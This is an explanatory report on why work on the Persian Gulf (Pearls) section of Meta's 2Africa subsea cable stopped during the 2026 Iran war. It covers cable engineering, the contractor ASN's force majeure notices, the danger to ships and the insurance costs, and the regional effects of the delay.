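# The Pause of Meta's 2Africa Subsea Cable in the Persian Gulf during the 2026 Iran War

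## The 2Africa cable, its Gulf extension and the war

2Africa is a subsea internet cable that runs around Africa and connects it to Europe, the Middle East and South Asia. In its full design, it is 45,000 km long, more than the Earth's circumference. A consortium of eight companies, led by Meta, jointly funds and owns the cable. Alcatel Submarine Networks (ASN), which belongs to the French state, makes and lays it.

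By the end of 2025 the consortium had finished most of the system. Pearls, a large extension to Oman, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia's Gulf coast, Kuwait, Iraq, Pakistan and India, was still unfinished and due to open in 2026. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran began attacking ships in and around the Strait of Hormuz, the passage between Iran and Oman that connects the Persian Gulf with the Gulf of Oman. In March Bloomberg reported that work on the Gulf section had stopped because ASN had told its customers that it could not continue safely.

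### How a subsea cable works

Subsea cables carry nearly all the data that crosses oceans, and satellites carry the rest. Each cable contains glass fibres about as thick as a hair. A laser sends light down each fibre, and equipment at the sending end varies the light to encode data. One fibre can carry dozens of wavelengths (colours) at once, each with its own data stream. Each fibre carries traffic in one direction, so engineers use them in pairs, and a cable's capacity is the combined capacity of its pairs.

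Light weakens as it travels through glass fiber, so the manufacturer builds a repeater into the cable about every 60 to 100 km. Each repeater is a sealed housing with amplifiers that restore the light's strength. The electricity for the repeaters has to come from shore, at thousands of volts, through a copper conductor inside the cable.

That supply is limited, so 2Africa spreads it over many fibre pairs at moderate power, a design the industry calls spatial division multiplexing. Doubling the power of the light in one pair raises its capacity by only a modest fixed amount, whereas using the same extra power to light a second pair doubles the total. Meta's *Connecting Africa and the World*, its November 2025 account of the project, gives the maximum for 2Africa as 16 fibre pairs, twice as many as in older systems.

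A long cable usually has a main line, called the trunk, and branches to individual countries. Each branch leaves the trunk at a branching unit, a housing on the seabed that sends some of the fibres or wavelengths towards the coast while the rest continue. Branches let designers keep the trunk away from hazards. Off the Congo, for example, where avalanches of sediment run down an underwater canyon, the trunk of 2Africa passes much further out to sea and branches serve the countries along the coast. A cut in the trunk affects all the traffic using that section, while a cut in a branch mostly affects one country.

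Each branch ends at a landing station, a coastal building where operators connect the subsea cable to networks on land. The station also houses the cable's lasers and power supply. The cable between two stations cannot carry traffic until an unbroken line of fibre connects them, even if most of it is already on the seabed.

### From survey to service

Construction begins with a survey, in which ships map the seabed with sonar and take samples so that planners can route the cable around rock, wrecks and steep slopes. The owners also need permits from the states whose waters the cable enters; Meta counts 50 jurisdictions for 2Africa. Meanwhile the manufacturer makes the cable and repeaters (ASN does this at Calais and Greenwich), and a cable ship loads them.

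The cable ship then moves slowly along the surveyed line and feeds the cable over its stern. In deep water the cable rests on the seabed. In shallow water, where anchors and fishing gear cause most of the damage to cables, the ship tows a plough that cuts a trench and buries the cable in it, which is much slower. The consortium buried 2Africa 50% deeper than earlier systems. The Persian Gulf is nowhere much more than 100 metres deep, so this slow work is the norm there. Oil and gas pipelines complicate it further, because a plough cannot cut through them and each crossing needs its own engineering. 2Africa had more than 60 such crossings before any cable went into service in the Gulf.

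The water near the beach is too shallow for the cable ship, so small local vessels and divers pull the end of the cable ashore and bury it while other boats keep traffic away. Technicians join the sections and test the whole line from end to end before opening it to customers. Meta and its partners used 35 offshore vessels on 2Africa, with a combined working time of nearly 32 years, not counting the inshore boats.

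### 2Africa: owners, countries and capacity

The first investors signed a memorandum in November 2018, and ASN won the contract in May 2019. The project was announced publicly on 14 May 2020 as a cable to 23 countries. These dates come from the consortium's website, 2Africa (2025), which also shows a series of missed deadlines. In September 2021 the consortium expected the cable to go live in late 2023. By April 2022, when it first brought the cable ashore, at Genoa, the target was 2024. It declared the core system complete in November 2025, although a section in the Red Sea was still missing. The project was already about two years late when the war began, so the war cannot explain all of the delay to Pearls.

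The eight members are:

- Meta
- Bayobab, part of the South African mobile group MTN
- center3, a subsidiary of Saudi Telecom (stc)
- CMI, the international arm of China Mobile
- Orange
- Telecom Egypt
- Vodafone
- WIOCC, an African wholesale carrier

Other companies, such as India's Bharti Airtel, take part in particular sections. The members call 2Africa an "open access" system, meaning that the consortium requires landing station operators to sell access to the cable on fair and equal terms and can disconnect any that refuse.

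How many countries the cable reaches depends on what one counts. Meta wrote in November 2025 that it lands in 33. In the same month 2Africa's website put the completed landings at "at least 17 countries". The likeliest explanation is that 33 is the figure for the full design, because the consortium had already used it in 2021 for a system of 46 landing points with Pearls included. Eight of the 33 are countries that only Pearls reaches: Oman, the UAE, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, Iraq, Pakistan and India. (Saudi Arabia has landings on its Red Sea coast as well.)

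The capacity figures need some care too. Meta gives a breakdown for the western section, from England to South Africa, where the trunk has eight fibre pairs and each pair carries 21 terabits per second (Tbps), a terabit being a trillion bits:

8 pairs × 21 Tbps = 168 Tbps

Meta nevertheless states a total of "up to 180 Tbps", which would require 22.5 Tbps per pair. It does not explain the 12 Tbps difference from 168 Tbps. The higher figure may be left over from the original design, which spread 180 Tbps over 16 pairs at 11.25 Tbps each. The difference matters little in practice. At 5 megabits per second for one high-definition film, 168 Tbps is enough for 33.6 million simultaneous streams and 180 Tbps for 36 million. But the calculation applies only to the western section, so neither total is the capacity that Gulf countries are waiting for.

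### Pearls

The consortium announced the Pearls extension on 28 September 2021. It raised the number of people in the countries served from 1.2 billion to 3 billion. Pearls therefore accounts for three-fifths of the total that Meta now advertises, and most of those people live in India and Pakistan. The figures are for whole populations, so they include many people who do not use the internet or whose traffic will never use this cable.

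At each landing point a local company brings the cable ashore or runs the landing station.

| Landing point | Local partner | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Salalah, Oman | Ooredoo Oman | Arabian Sea |
| Barka, Oman | Ooredoo Oman | Gulf of Oman |
| Kalba, UAE | e& (formerly Etisalat) | Gulf of Oman |
| Doha, Qatar | Vodafone Qatar | Persian Gulf |
| Manama, Bahrain | stc | Persian Gulf |
| Al Khobar, Saudi Arabia | stc | Persian Gulf |
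| Kuwait City, Kuwait | KEMS Zajil | Persian Gulf |
| Al-Faw, Iraq | ITPC, a state company | Persian Gulf |
| Karachi, Pakistan | Transworld Associates | Arabian Sea |
| Mumbai, India | Bharti Airtel | Arabian Sea |

The list has changed since 2021. The original announcement included a second Emirati landing at Abu Dhabi, inside the Persian Gulf, and did not mention Salalah.

Five of the ten points in the table are inside the Persian Gulf, which both the cable and the ship that lays it can reach by sea only through the Strait of Hormuz. The other five are outside. Pakistan and India are far from the strait, and Bharti Airtel had brought the cable ashore in India by March 2025. Kalba and Barka are much closer to the fighting, but a ship from the Indian Ocean can reach them without passing through the strait. "The Gulf section" of 2Africa means the part that serves Qatar, Bahrain, eastern Saudi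 Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq.

### The war and the strait, February to December 2026

On 28 February the United States and Israel jointly struck Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the branch of Iran's armed forces that patrols the strait, responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at US bases in the region, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026).

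The Guards warned ships off on the first day of the war, and on 2 March a senior Guards official declared the strait closed and threatened to fire on any ship that tried to pass, as The Korea Times (2026) reported. Many accounts date the closure slightly later, to 4 March, when the Guards claimed "complete control" of the strait, according to Oman Observer's *Iran claims complete control of the Hormuz Strait* (2026). A day later they denied a full closure and said they were turning away only ships that belonged to the United States, Israel, European countries and their supporters, according to S&P Global's *Iran says targeting Western-linked ships at Hormuz, denies full closure* (2026). The narrower ban made little difference for 2Africa, since it would still cover a ship of the French state's cable company.

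A two-week ceasefire followed on 8 April (7 April in Washington, so sources give both dates). Talks in Pakistan failed within days, and on 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports. Officially, the blockade applied only to ships travelling to or from Iran. On 17 April Iran announced that the strait was open again. The Journal's *A timeline of the Iran conflict and talks aimed at ending it* (2026) records that the reopening did not last. On 21 April President Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely.

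Sources disagree on when this first blockade ended, but 18 June is a better date than 29 May. Some give the May date, probably because Trump wrote in a post that day that the blockade "will now be lifted", as quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Trump Says U.S. Will End Naval Blockade of Iran*. But US forces were still warning Iranian ships away the next day, according to sailors interviewed by an Iranian news agency and cited in China Daily's *Iran* (2026). US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, announced the end of the blockade only on 18 June, as Michigan Public's *U.S. lifts blockade on Iranian ports* (2026) reported at the time.

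It also fits the diplomacy. On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final settlement, and Iran agreed to let commercial ships through free of charge during that period. This was the best chance for shipping since February, but the two sides were exchanging fire again by the end of June. On 7 July the United States accused Iran of striking three ships in the strait and bombed dozens of targets in response, though some reports put the bombing on 8 July, the day Trump called the ceasefire "over". The US strikes came less than three weeks after the blockade ended.

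Trump reimposed the blockade on 13 July, according to The Nightly's *US-Iran war enters sixth month and a period of greater uncertainty*. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a settlement. The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026) reported that in late September negotiators in New York were exploring a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift the blockade.

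By early December no such deal was in force and the fighting had worsened. Iran had struck at least 15 commercial ships in two weeks, its most intense attacks since the summer, according to a New York Times report that International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) summarised on 3 December. On 4 December Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported. The blockade was still in place, and US forces had redirected at least 163 vessels.

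Ships were still using the strait, however. The US military reported that over 4,000 merchant ships had left the Gulf with its help in recent months. It also said the passage was free of mines, although it had destroyed two Iranian mine-laying drones within a week. Iran claimed ships were hitting mines every day, but independent monitors had trouble confirming this.

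## Why work on the Gulf section stopped in March 2026

On 12 March 2026, twelve days into the war, Bloomberg reported in an article carried by Gulf Times that Meta and its partners had paused the Gulf section of 2Africa. According to people familiar with the matter, ASN could no longer work safely in the Gulf and had sent its customers force majeure notices. A force majeure clause excuses a party from performing a contract when an event outside its control prevents it from doing so. In the notices, ASN told customers it was currently unable to fulfil its cable contracts.

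Almost everything that anyone has since written about the stoppage goes back to this one article, so its sourcing matters.

### The evidence for the stoppage

Bloomberg's sources are unnamed and include ASN customers, some of whom asked for anonymity because the subject was politically and commercially sensitive. ASN referred questions to Meta, and Meta declined to comment. The article does not reproduce or date the notices, or list the contracts they cover. ASN presumably sent them after the war began. They probably covered more than 2Africa, since they went to several customers and concerned ASN's "cable-related contracts" in general.

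The core of the story is solid all the same. A customer who has received a notice knows at first hand that it exists, and both companies passed up the chance to deny it. Ship-tracking data also fit what Bloomberg wrote about the Ile de Batz, the ASN ship that had been working in the Gulf for some months and was now "stranded by Dammam", a port on Saudi Arabia's Gulf coast. (Stranded here means unable to leave, not aground.)

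VesselFinder's page *ILE DE BATZ*, which uses the position signals ships broadcast, records the ship reaching Dammam on 18 February, ten days before the first strikes. The ship was therefore already in Dammam or working nearby when the war began, and had not gone there for shelter. Dammam adjoins Al Khobar, where Pearls is due to come ashore, and lies about 600 km west of the Strait of Hormuz.

The Ile de Batz is 140 metres long, dates from 2001 and sails under the French flag. Alcatel Submarine Networks' *Sustainability Report 2025* (2026) lists it as one of four laying ships in a fleet of seven; the other three do maintenance. With the Ile de Batz stuck, ASN could not use a quarter of its laying ships, so it had a strong commercial reason to get the vessel out whatever happened to Pearls. The loss falls mainly on the French state, which owns 80% of the company; Nokia owns the other 20%.

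Bloomberg reported that a large part of the cable was on the seabed but that ASN had not yet connected it to all the landing stations. Bloomberg did not name the unconnected stations. Kalba, on the UAE's Gulf of Oman coast, was probably already connected, because EnterpriseAM reported in *Iran war delays Meta’s subsea cable plans in the Gulf* that the cable had landed in the UAE earlier in 2026 and that e& had linked it to one of its data centres. The unconnected stations were therefore most likely among the five landing points inside the Persian Gulf.

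### What later accounts changed

Other outlets introduced errors when they retold the story. *Stuck in Hostile Waters*, a commentary from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, says Meta announced the suspension in mid-March, but Bloomberg reported that Meta declined to comment. The difference matters because a public announcement would normally include a reason and perhaps a new date, and Meta has given customers neither.

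Developing Telecoms' *2Africa Pearls deployment on hold as ASN cites force majeure* similarly attributes to ASN information that Bloomberg got from unnamed people. It also places the Ile de Batz inside the port of Dammam, as does Mobile Europe's *ASN ceases work on 2Africa cable citing force majeure*. Heise's *Submarine cable system 2Africa* places the ship in port too, but doesn't name the port. Bloomberg wrote only that the ship was "by" Dammam, which could also mean it was anchored outside the port.

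TechRadar's *Meta's massive undersea cable project has been put on hold* makes a more serious mistake in saying that ASN's March notices concerned the Red Sea. The notices concerned the Gulf, where the ship was. 2Africa's Red Sea section is also unfinished, but Meta had disclosed in November 2025, four months before the Iran war, that work there had stopped, and attributed the stoppage to Houthi attacks and permit problems.

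By April, The Maritime Executive's *Why Network Engineers Are Worried About the Strait of Hormuz Crisis* (2026) had reported that ASN had "abandoned" the final five kilometres of beach landing, and that some of the projects halted in the Gulf were 90% complete. The article draws heavily on an analysis by FastNetMon, a British cybersecurity firm, but gives no source for the five kilometres and does not make clear whether the distance applies to one landing or to each of them. If the figure is right, much of the remaining work is close to the beach and does not need a cable ship. "Abandoned" is too strong in any case, because a force majeure notice suspends work rather than ending it.

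In May the maritime data company Windward gave a different cause. Iran's military spokesman had declared on 9 May that the country would charge fees on internet cables, and Windward wrote on X that this had prompted ASN to pause all its repair operations in the region (The National, 2026). This cannot explain the pause on Pearls, because customers had ASN's notices two months before the declaration. Also, e-Marine of the UAE, not ASN, normally repairs cables in the Gulf, according to Mauldin (2026) in *Navigating Hostile Waters*, an analysis for the telecoms research firm TeleGeography. The work ASN is known to have stopped in March was installation.

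### Why it was unsafe to continue

Bloomberg's article cites safety as the reason but gives little detail. The rest of the explanation has to be inferred from how cable ships work and what was happening around the ship involved.

Iran was attacking commercial ships with drones and missiles, mostly in and around the strait. The Ile de Batz, near Dammam, was far from the strait but still within range. Iran had also attacked all seven Arab countries where Pearls is due to land, according to Mobile Europe, so the ship's crew would have been working off coasts under attack.

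A ship laying cable cannot quickly speed up or turn away from danger as most ships can, because it is attached to the cable at its stern and, in shallow water, to the plough. Before leaving, the crew has to recover the plough, or cut the cable, seal the end and leave it on the seabed with a marker. The ship also has to hold its position, often for a day or more, while technicians join two lengths of cable. Windward's *Alcatel Pauses Gulf Subsea Cable Repairs as Iran Demands ‘Protection Fees’* describes repair ships as large, easy to identify and unable to speed away from a threat. Windward sells ship-tracking services and has an interest in alarming its readers, but here it is only describing how repair ships work, and the description also fits an installation ship at a joint. Alan Mauldin, the TeleGeography analyst, told Bloomberg that cable ships would not operate amid active military operations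 because "it's too risky".

The seabed was also a hazard, because Gulf states shot down many Iranian missiles and some of the debris fell into the water without exploding. Mauldin told Bloomberg that even after the shooting stopped, ships would have to survey the seafloor before anyone could lay cable again, according to EnterpriseAM's summary of the report. The German Marshall Fund commentary also cites the danger of sea mines. Both hazards matter more to a cable ship than to a tanker, because a cable plough cuts into the sediment where a shell or mine may lie. The survey that ASN used to plan the route predates the war, so it doesn't show what has fallen there since.

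The Ile de Batz was already inside the Gulf and could reach Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Iraq without passing through the strait, so the closure alone does not obviously explain why work stopped. But ASN makes its cable and repeaters in Europe, and any heavy equipment not yet on board would have had to come through the strait on another ship. The closure also prevented the ship from leaving for its next job, even if it finished this one.

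Insurance adds to the difficulty. A ship's ordinary policy generally excludes war, so the owner buys separate war-risk cover. Insurers charge an additional premium to enter areas they list as dangerous, often for seven days at a time, and they can usually cancel or reprice the cover at short notice. On seven-day terms, a tanker's owner pays one premium for a one-day crossing, while a cable ship's owner pays eight for eight weeks of work, each at that week's rate. The rates ASN paid or was offered are not public. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026), a Reuters report, expected higher insurance costs to complicate cable repairs in wartime, and ships that lay new cable buy insurance in the same market.

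ASN also had to consider the people on board, who are civilians. Seafarers' employment agreements commonly allow them to refuse to sail into a war zone. In its *Persian Gulf* advice, the French International Register, one of France's official ship registers, asks shipowners to be "extremely vigilant" in their risk analyses before any transit of the strait and to make themselves known to the French navy's information centre. The advice does not ban transit, and ASN itself made the decision to stop.

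The attacks would have been enough to halt the work in March, because the ship could not avoid them. A ceasefire would not restart the work, mainly because of debris, mines and insurance.

### What force majeure does

The contract between ASN and the consortium is not public, so this part describes general practice and not the terms for 2Africa.

Whether a war counts as force majeure depends largely on which country's law governs the contract. Under English law, which parties often choose for international projects, force majeure exists only if the contract provides for it, and the wording determines which events count. The French civil code has a default rule, which requires that the event be outside the party's control, that the party could not reasonably have foreseen it when signing, and that suitable measures could not have avoided its effects. The consortium announced 2Africa, with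 ASN as its builder, in 2020 and Pearls in 2021. By then, a war that closed the Strait of Hormuz had been imaginable for decades, which is one reason contracts tend to name war explicitly instead of relying on a general test.

A supplier that invokes the clause usually has to show that the event prevents the work, not just that it makes the work more expensive. It must notify the customer promptly, which may be why ASN sent its notices so soon. It must also limit the effects where it reasonably can and resume work once the obstacle is gone.

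The clause mainly affects deadlines. The completion date normally moves back by at least as long as the event lasts, and the supplier does not owe the daily or weekly damages for lateness that would otherwise build up. 2Africa was already about two years behind its original schedule before the war, and if any of that delay was ASN's fault, the notices would not excuse it.

Contracts differ on who pays for a delay. Under many, each side bears its own costs, so the supplier pays for the idle ship and crew while the customer goes without the cable. If a cable ship costs $100,000 a day (a round number for illustration), each month of waiting costs $3 million. Some construction contracts make an exception for war and let the supplier recover its extra costs from the customer.

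The Italian energy contractor Saipem kept working, but its extra costs give an idea of the sums at stake. According to Euronext, it spent about €70 million more than planned in the first half of 2026 on protecting its staff and working around logistical problems. It expected similar extra costs in the second half and was in talks with customers such as Saudi Aramco and QatarEnergy, from whom it hoped to recover part of the money in 2027.

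ASN's notices do not excuse delays by companies further down the chain. A consortium member that has already sold capacity on Pearls to a bank or mobile operator has a separate contract with that buyer, which needs its own clause to excuse the delay. Without one, the buyer may have grounds for a refund or a claim.

Contracts also tend to limit how long a suspension can last, and either party may have the right to terminate after a set period, often three to six months. By early December the stoppage had lasted almost nine months, so that period may well have expired. Nothing suggests that either party has terminated, and both have good reason not to, since most of the cable is already on the seabed. TechRadar expected the partners to need new contracts before work could resume. They might, but an ordinary force majeure clause keeps the existing contract in force, so they would more likely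 have to agree on a new schedule and on who pays for the new survey.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran also hit digital infrastructure on land in March. The Straits Times reported that Iranian strikes directly hit two Amazon Web Services cloud facilities in the UAE and damaged infrastructure near another in Bahrain. The Revolutionary Guards named Microsoft, Google, Apple and Nvidia among the American technology companies they regarded as legitimate targets.

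The circumstances suggest but do not establish that Meta stopped work because its cable might be the next target. The two events came within days of each other, and Meta is American, like the companies on the Guards' list. A landing station, like a data centre, is full of computing and power equipment, and at Kalba the cable runs into a data centre.

But ASN reportedly stopped because it could not work safely at sea. The French company sent notices to several customers, not just Meta. Work also stopped on other cables in the Gulf, including Fibre in Gulf, which the Qatari operator Ooredoo leads, according to BusinessDay's version of the Bloomberg story. Dangerous conditions at sea explain both stoppages, whereas a threat to American technology companies would not explain why a Qatari project stopped. The German Marshall Fund commentary also noted that nobody had yet deliberately attacked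 an undersea cable in the conflict.

The strikes were at most a background worry when work stopped in March, but they may still affect the cable's future. They showed that Iran would hit commercial digital infrastructure in the Gulf states, and the owners have to consider that before they spend more on a half-finished cable.

### From March to December

The Ile de Batz was still in the Persian Gulf at its last available position, from around early April. Its whereabouts since then are unclear.

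The cable ship may have left the Gulf. About 20,000 seafarers were stuck there on hundreds of ships in late May, according to Tan and Chow of Reuters, but the way out opened for a time in the following weeks. In June, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, got 115 ships and about 2,500 crew members out in three and a half days (Robinet, *Strait of Hormuz*, UN news service, 2026). It then suspended the operation after an attack on a commercial vessel.

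Some companies went ahead without it. The French line CMA CGM brought out a container ship that had been in the Gulf since the start of the war, according to *CMA CGM Containership Uses Iranian Route Through Strait of Hormuz* (The Maritime Executive, 2026). Two Maersk ships followed on the night of 1 July, and by then the German line Hapag-Lloyd had moved all its affected ships out, S&P Global (2026) reported. About 8,000 sailors were still stranded on 5 July, according to *The Race To Rescue 8,000 Sailors Still Stranded Behind Hormuz* (Soon and Stapczynski, 2026).

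That window gave ASN a choice between taking the Ile de Batz out of the Gulf and keeping it there. Taking it out would have freed a quarter of ASN's laying fleet for paid work elsewhere, but a ship would have had to come back in through the strait before work on Pearls could resume. Keeping it there would have made sense only if ASN expected to start again soon, and the renewed fighting in July gave it little reason to expect that.

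There is no sign that work has resumed, and neither Meta nor ASN appears to have announced a restart or a new date to replace the original 2026 target. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran suspected of sending ships to map, operate against undersea internet cables*, TeleGeography still counted 2Africa in early November among three cables under construction in the strait and considered it the closest to completion. An online encyclopedia entry described Pearls as "delayed indefinitely" as of about 20 November, but its source for the stoppage is a trade report from mid-March, so it adds little recent evidence.

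With less than a month of 2026 left, the consortium will almost certainly miss its target for the Gulf. It would need a seabed survey, a ship, permits and insurance before it could resume laying cable. The consortium could in principle open the sections outside the Gulf earlier, but it has not said whether it will.

### Why oil recovered and cable work did not

Oil shipments had recovered to about 82% of their pre-war level by October, which raises the question of why one cable ship could not work when so many tankers could sail.

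Oil companies were sending ships in spite of the danger, so the recovery in oil is not good evidence that the water had become safe. Attacks on ships in the strait reached a record high that same month, The Straits Times reported, though counts vary. At the end of October Oman rescued a ship's crew and Iran claimed to have immobilised three tankers, according to Noovo Info's *Détroit d’Ormuz* (2026). On 18 November Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, reported that an attack on one of its ships had injured eleven people and left one sailor missing, according to Ibrahim's *Attaque contre un navire dans le détroit d’Ormuz, un marin porté disparu* (2026), written for Syria's state news agency.

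A very large crude carrier holds about two million barrels, worth $160 million at a round $80 a barrel. The seller gets that money within weeks, and it can cover a high insurance premium and extra pay for the crew. A cable earns its money over about 25 years. Opening it a year late is expensive for its owners, but they can still collect most of the income afterwards.

Tankers and cable ships differ even more in exposure than in money. A tanker at 13 knots covers 24 km in an hour, while a ship burying cable usually covers less than 1 km. Tankers can also choose when to sail. On 8 July, the day the IMO urged shipping companies to suspend their transits, the tanker Lila Vadinar tried to leave with oil from Kuwait and turned back into the Gulf, according to S&P Global, while another large tanker got out. The Lila Vadinar lost only some time by turning back, but a cable ship that breaks off mid-job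 has to find the end of its cable, lift it and join it again.

Military help also suits tankers better than cable ships. US forces guided thousands of merchant ships out of the Gulf on journeys that took hours along a known lane. Protecting a cable ship would mean guarding one slow vessel for weeks in the waters of several countries. The US military described the passage through the strait as free of mines, but that did not establish that the seabed was clear off Doha or Kuwait City, where a plough would have to dig.

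Cable laying also depends on far fewer ships than cargo transport does, so average traffic figures are a poor guide to it. Before the war, 125 to 140 ships passed through the strait every day. If some owners refuse to go, others will take the cargo, and traffic will recover even if some owners still consider the risk unacceptable. ASN has four laying ships. If it decides not to send one, work on Pearls will remain stopped unless the consortium finds another contractor that has a suitable ship and is willing to take more risk.

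Saipem complicates this explanation because it does offshore construction as well as transport, and it kept working. It also planned about ten more crossings of the strait. Marine construction in the Gulf was therefore still possible in 2026 for a contractor whose customers were national oil companies that had urgent work and ample money, and that might share the extra cost. It is unknown whether the 2Africa consortium ever offered ASN similar terms. If it did not, price as well as danger may have kept the Gulf section closed since the summer.

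## What the delay means for Africa, the Gulf and South Asia

The pause does not reduce the capacity that 2Africa already provides in Africa, because the consortium had finished the core system around the continent, except for the Red Sea section, before the war. TeleGeography's *New Regional Map Depicts 77 Cable Systems Connected to Africa* says the first parts entered service in 2024, and the consortium's 2Africa website describes the cable as ready for service "in most landing countries". African networks are still waiting for a path on the same cable to the Gulf states, Pakistan and India.

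East Africa already has other cable routes to the Gulf and South Asia. TEAMS has linked Kenya to the UAE since 2009, and Seacom, which opened the same year, connects East Africa to Mumbai. Pearls would add a great deal of capacity and a backup route. For East Africa, the missing Red Sea section is probably a bigger loss, since most African international traffic goes to Europe and 2Africa can currently carry it there only by the longer route around the Cape of Good Hope.

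### The $36.9 billion estimate

Meta wrote in November 2025 that 2Africa could add up to $36.9 billion to Africa's GDP within two to three years of operation, an estimate that excludes Pearls.

It comes from *Economic Impact of 2Africa* (Anderson and O'Connor, 2020), a study by RTI International, an American non-profit research institute. Facebook (now Meta) sponsored RTI's related research on cables in six African countries, according to RTI's *Powerful New Research Documents the Economic Development Impact and Potential*.

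The study starts with prices. RTI polled telecoms experts, who expected 2Africa to make broadband 5% to 7% cheaper than it would otherwise have been. The next two steps use results from a 2019 study for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, which covered 34 sub-Saharan countries from 2010 to 2017. That study had to deal with the fact that broadband can make a country richer while richer countries also buy more broadband, so it estimated both effects together. For mobile broadband and a 7% price cut, the calculation runs:

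7% × 0.311 = 2.2% more subscriptions per person

2.2% × 0.246 = 0.54% more GDP per person

The same steps for fixed broadband add only 0.05%, and the total after rounding is 0.58%. Applying that to an African economy of $6.3 trillion gives the $36.9 billion. A 5% price cut gives the study's lower figure of $26.4 billion.

More than nine-tenths of the gain comes from mobile broadband, and all of it depends on the experts' guess about prices. Each percentage point that prices fall adds about $5.3 billion, so the two experts who thought prices might fall by 10% implied a total above $50 billion. If operators kept the savings instead of passing them on, which Anderson and O'Connor acknowledge is possible, the method would give zero.

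The study's range is also in purchasing power parity dollars, which adjust for lower prices in poorer countries. Facebook's *The impact of connecting the world with subsea cables* (2020) explained this, but Meta's 2025 account left it out. At market exchange rates, the range is $10.1 billion to $14.2 billion.

Anderson and O'Connor published their study in November 2020, ten months before the consortium announced Pearls. They describe a 37,000 km cable with landings in 16 African countries, and their estimate covers only Africa's GDP. The stoppage in the Gulf therefore does not reduce the estimate. The Red Sea gap might reduce it, because they assumed that a complete core system would open in 2023 or 2024.

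### Reactions in Africa

No African operator or regulator appears to have commented publicly on the pause since March, possibly because their part of the cable works. Several of the largest operators also belong to the consortium, and Meta has not commented either.

African news coverage has mostly retold Bloomberg's report, but Okeke (2026), in *Iran-Israel War and Houthi Attacks Halt Meta's 2Africa Subsea Cable Project*, also called the delay a significant setback for African internet expansion. Okeke argues that Pearls was central to linking African coastal markets with Asia, and that this link affects bandwidth costs, access to cloud services and the growth of data centres. The argument is fair for trade with Asia, where another large cable would probably push prices down, but it seems overstated for the whole continent because Pearls does not help traffic to Europe.

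Investment in other African cables has continued. In September, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *Ageing Safe cable prompts new R1.7-billion Indian Ocean link* that Orange, a member of the consortium, will build a 320 Tbps cable from Réunion to South Africa. It is meant to replace an old cable, starting in 2028, so it is not a response to the war.

### Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar

These four countries lose the most because their only landing points on 2Africa are inside the Persian Gulf. There is no sign that any of these landing points is in service, and it is hard to establish how far work on each had progressed. In Bahrain, center3 and the local stc company had finished the marine survey by February 2023, according to the mobile operators' trade association GSMA (2023), but it is unclear whether the cable has come ashore since.

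All four countries already have international cables. Two of these cables, FALCON and GBI, land in all four and leave the Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz. Operators can also send traffic overland through Saudi Arabia. The countries therefore stay connected despite the delay, but they depend for longer on older cables that share the same route through the strait.

Pearls would also have run through the strait, so it would not have protected the four countries from a disaster there. It would have helped with the more common problem of a fault on a single cable. The other new cables that could have done this are also late: Fibre in Gulf, which would serve all four countries, and SeaMeWe-6, which is due to land in Qatar and Bahrain. BusinessDay reported that work on SeaMeWe-6 has stopped.

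Saudi Arabia is better placed because it also has 2Africa landings on its Red Sea coast. The pause hurts center3, as EnterpriseAM's Saudi edition noted. But center3's parent, stc, owns a land network that reaches all the neighbouring countries, and it could earn some money carrying traffic that would otherwise have used Pearls.

### The UAE and Oman

The UAE may already have the capacity it needs from 2Africa. On 9 February, less than three weeks before the war, e& (2026) announced that it had connected the cable to its SmartHub data centre, bringing the cable's capacity "into service locally". This landing is at Kalba, outside the Strait of Hormuz.

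The UAE also has many alternatives. Recent additions include Al Khaleej, a cable to Bahrain and other Gulf states, and a fibre link from Dubai to Barka and Salalah in Oman, according to EnterpriseAM. Semafor's *Gulf expands data connectivity with new subsea cable system* (2026) reported that du, the rival of e&, is working on a landing for a cable from Singapore and India. The UAE loses business for now, because it wants to be the place where traffic between Europe, Africa and Asia changes networks, and 2Africa was supposed to bring traffic to Kalba from Doha, Kuwait City and Al-Faw.

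Oman's position is less clear. Ooredoo Oman agreed in 2024 to land 2Africa at Barka and Salalah, Zawya reported, and has since opened a landing station at Salalah, according to Mobile Europe. Neither report establishes that the cable has arrived.

The delay is less of a problem for Oman, though. Omantel, its largest operator, has six landing stations in the country, and the company's *Enabling Global Reach* lists AAE-1, FALCON, GBI and TW1 among the cables that use them. Ooredoo runs a landing of SEA-ME-WE 5, which connects Singapore to France. Much of Oman's coast faces the open ocean, so it can add cables that don't pass through the strait.

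### Pakistan and India

The cable has landed in both countries, and neither appears to have announced that it is carrying traffic.

In February 2025, Transworld Associates announced in *A Historic Moment For Pakistan!* (2025) that 2Africa had come ashore at Karachi. The company's chief technical officer said that ships would lay the deep-sea part from April 2025 and that the system would be fully operational by late 2025, Nukta reported. That date had slipped before the war. In September 2025 a senior official told a parliamentary committee that three new cables would link Pakistan with Europe in 12 to 18 months, according to Dawn's *Cable damage off Yemen blamed for internet slowdown* (2025). That meant between September 2026 and March 2027 for the three cables, which are presumably 2Africa, Africa-1 and SeaMeWe-6. A minister's answer in The News' *NA Question-Hour* (2026) suggests that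 all three had landed by May 2026.

Pakistan needs the extra capacity more than most countries. Its regulator counted seven cables serving the country in 2024, The Standard reported, and damage to one was enough to slow the internet. Total bandwidth was 13.2 Tbps when SeaMeWe-6 arrived, according to Gulf News' *How Pakistan joins the world’s fastest undersea internet network*. The initial 4 Tbps from that cable would raise the total by about 30%, though the article says nearly 40%.

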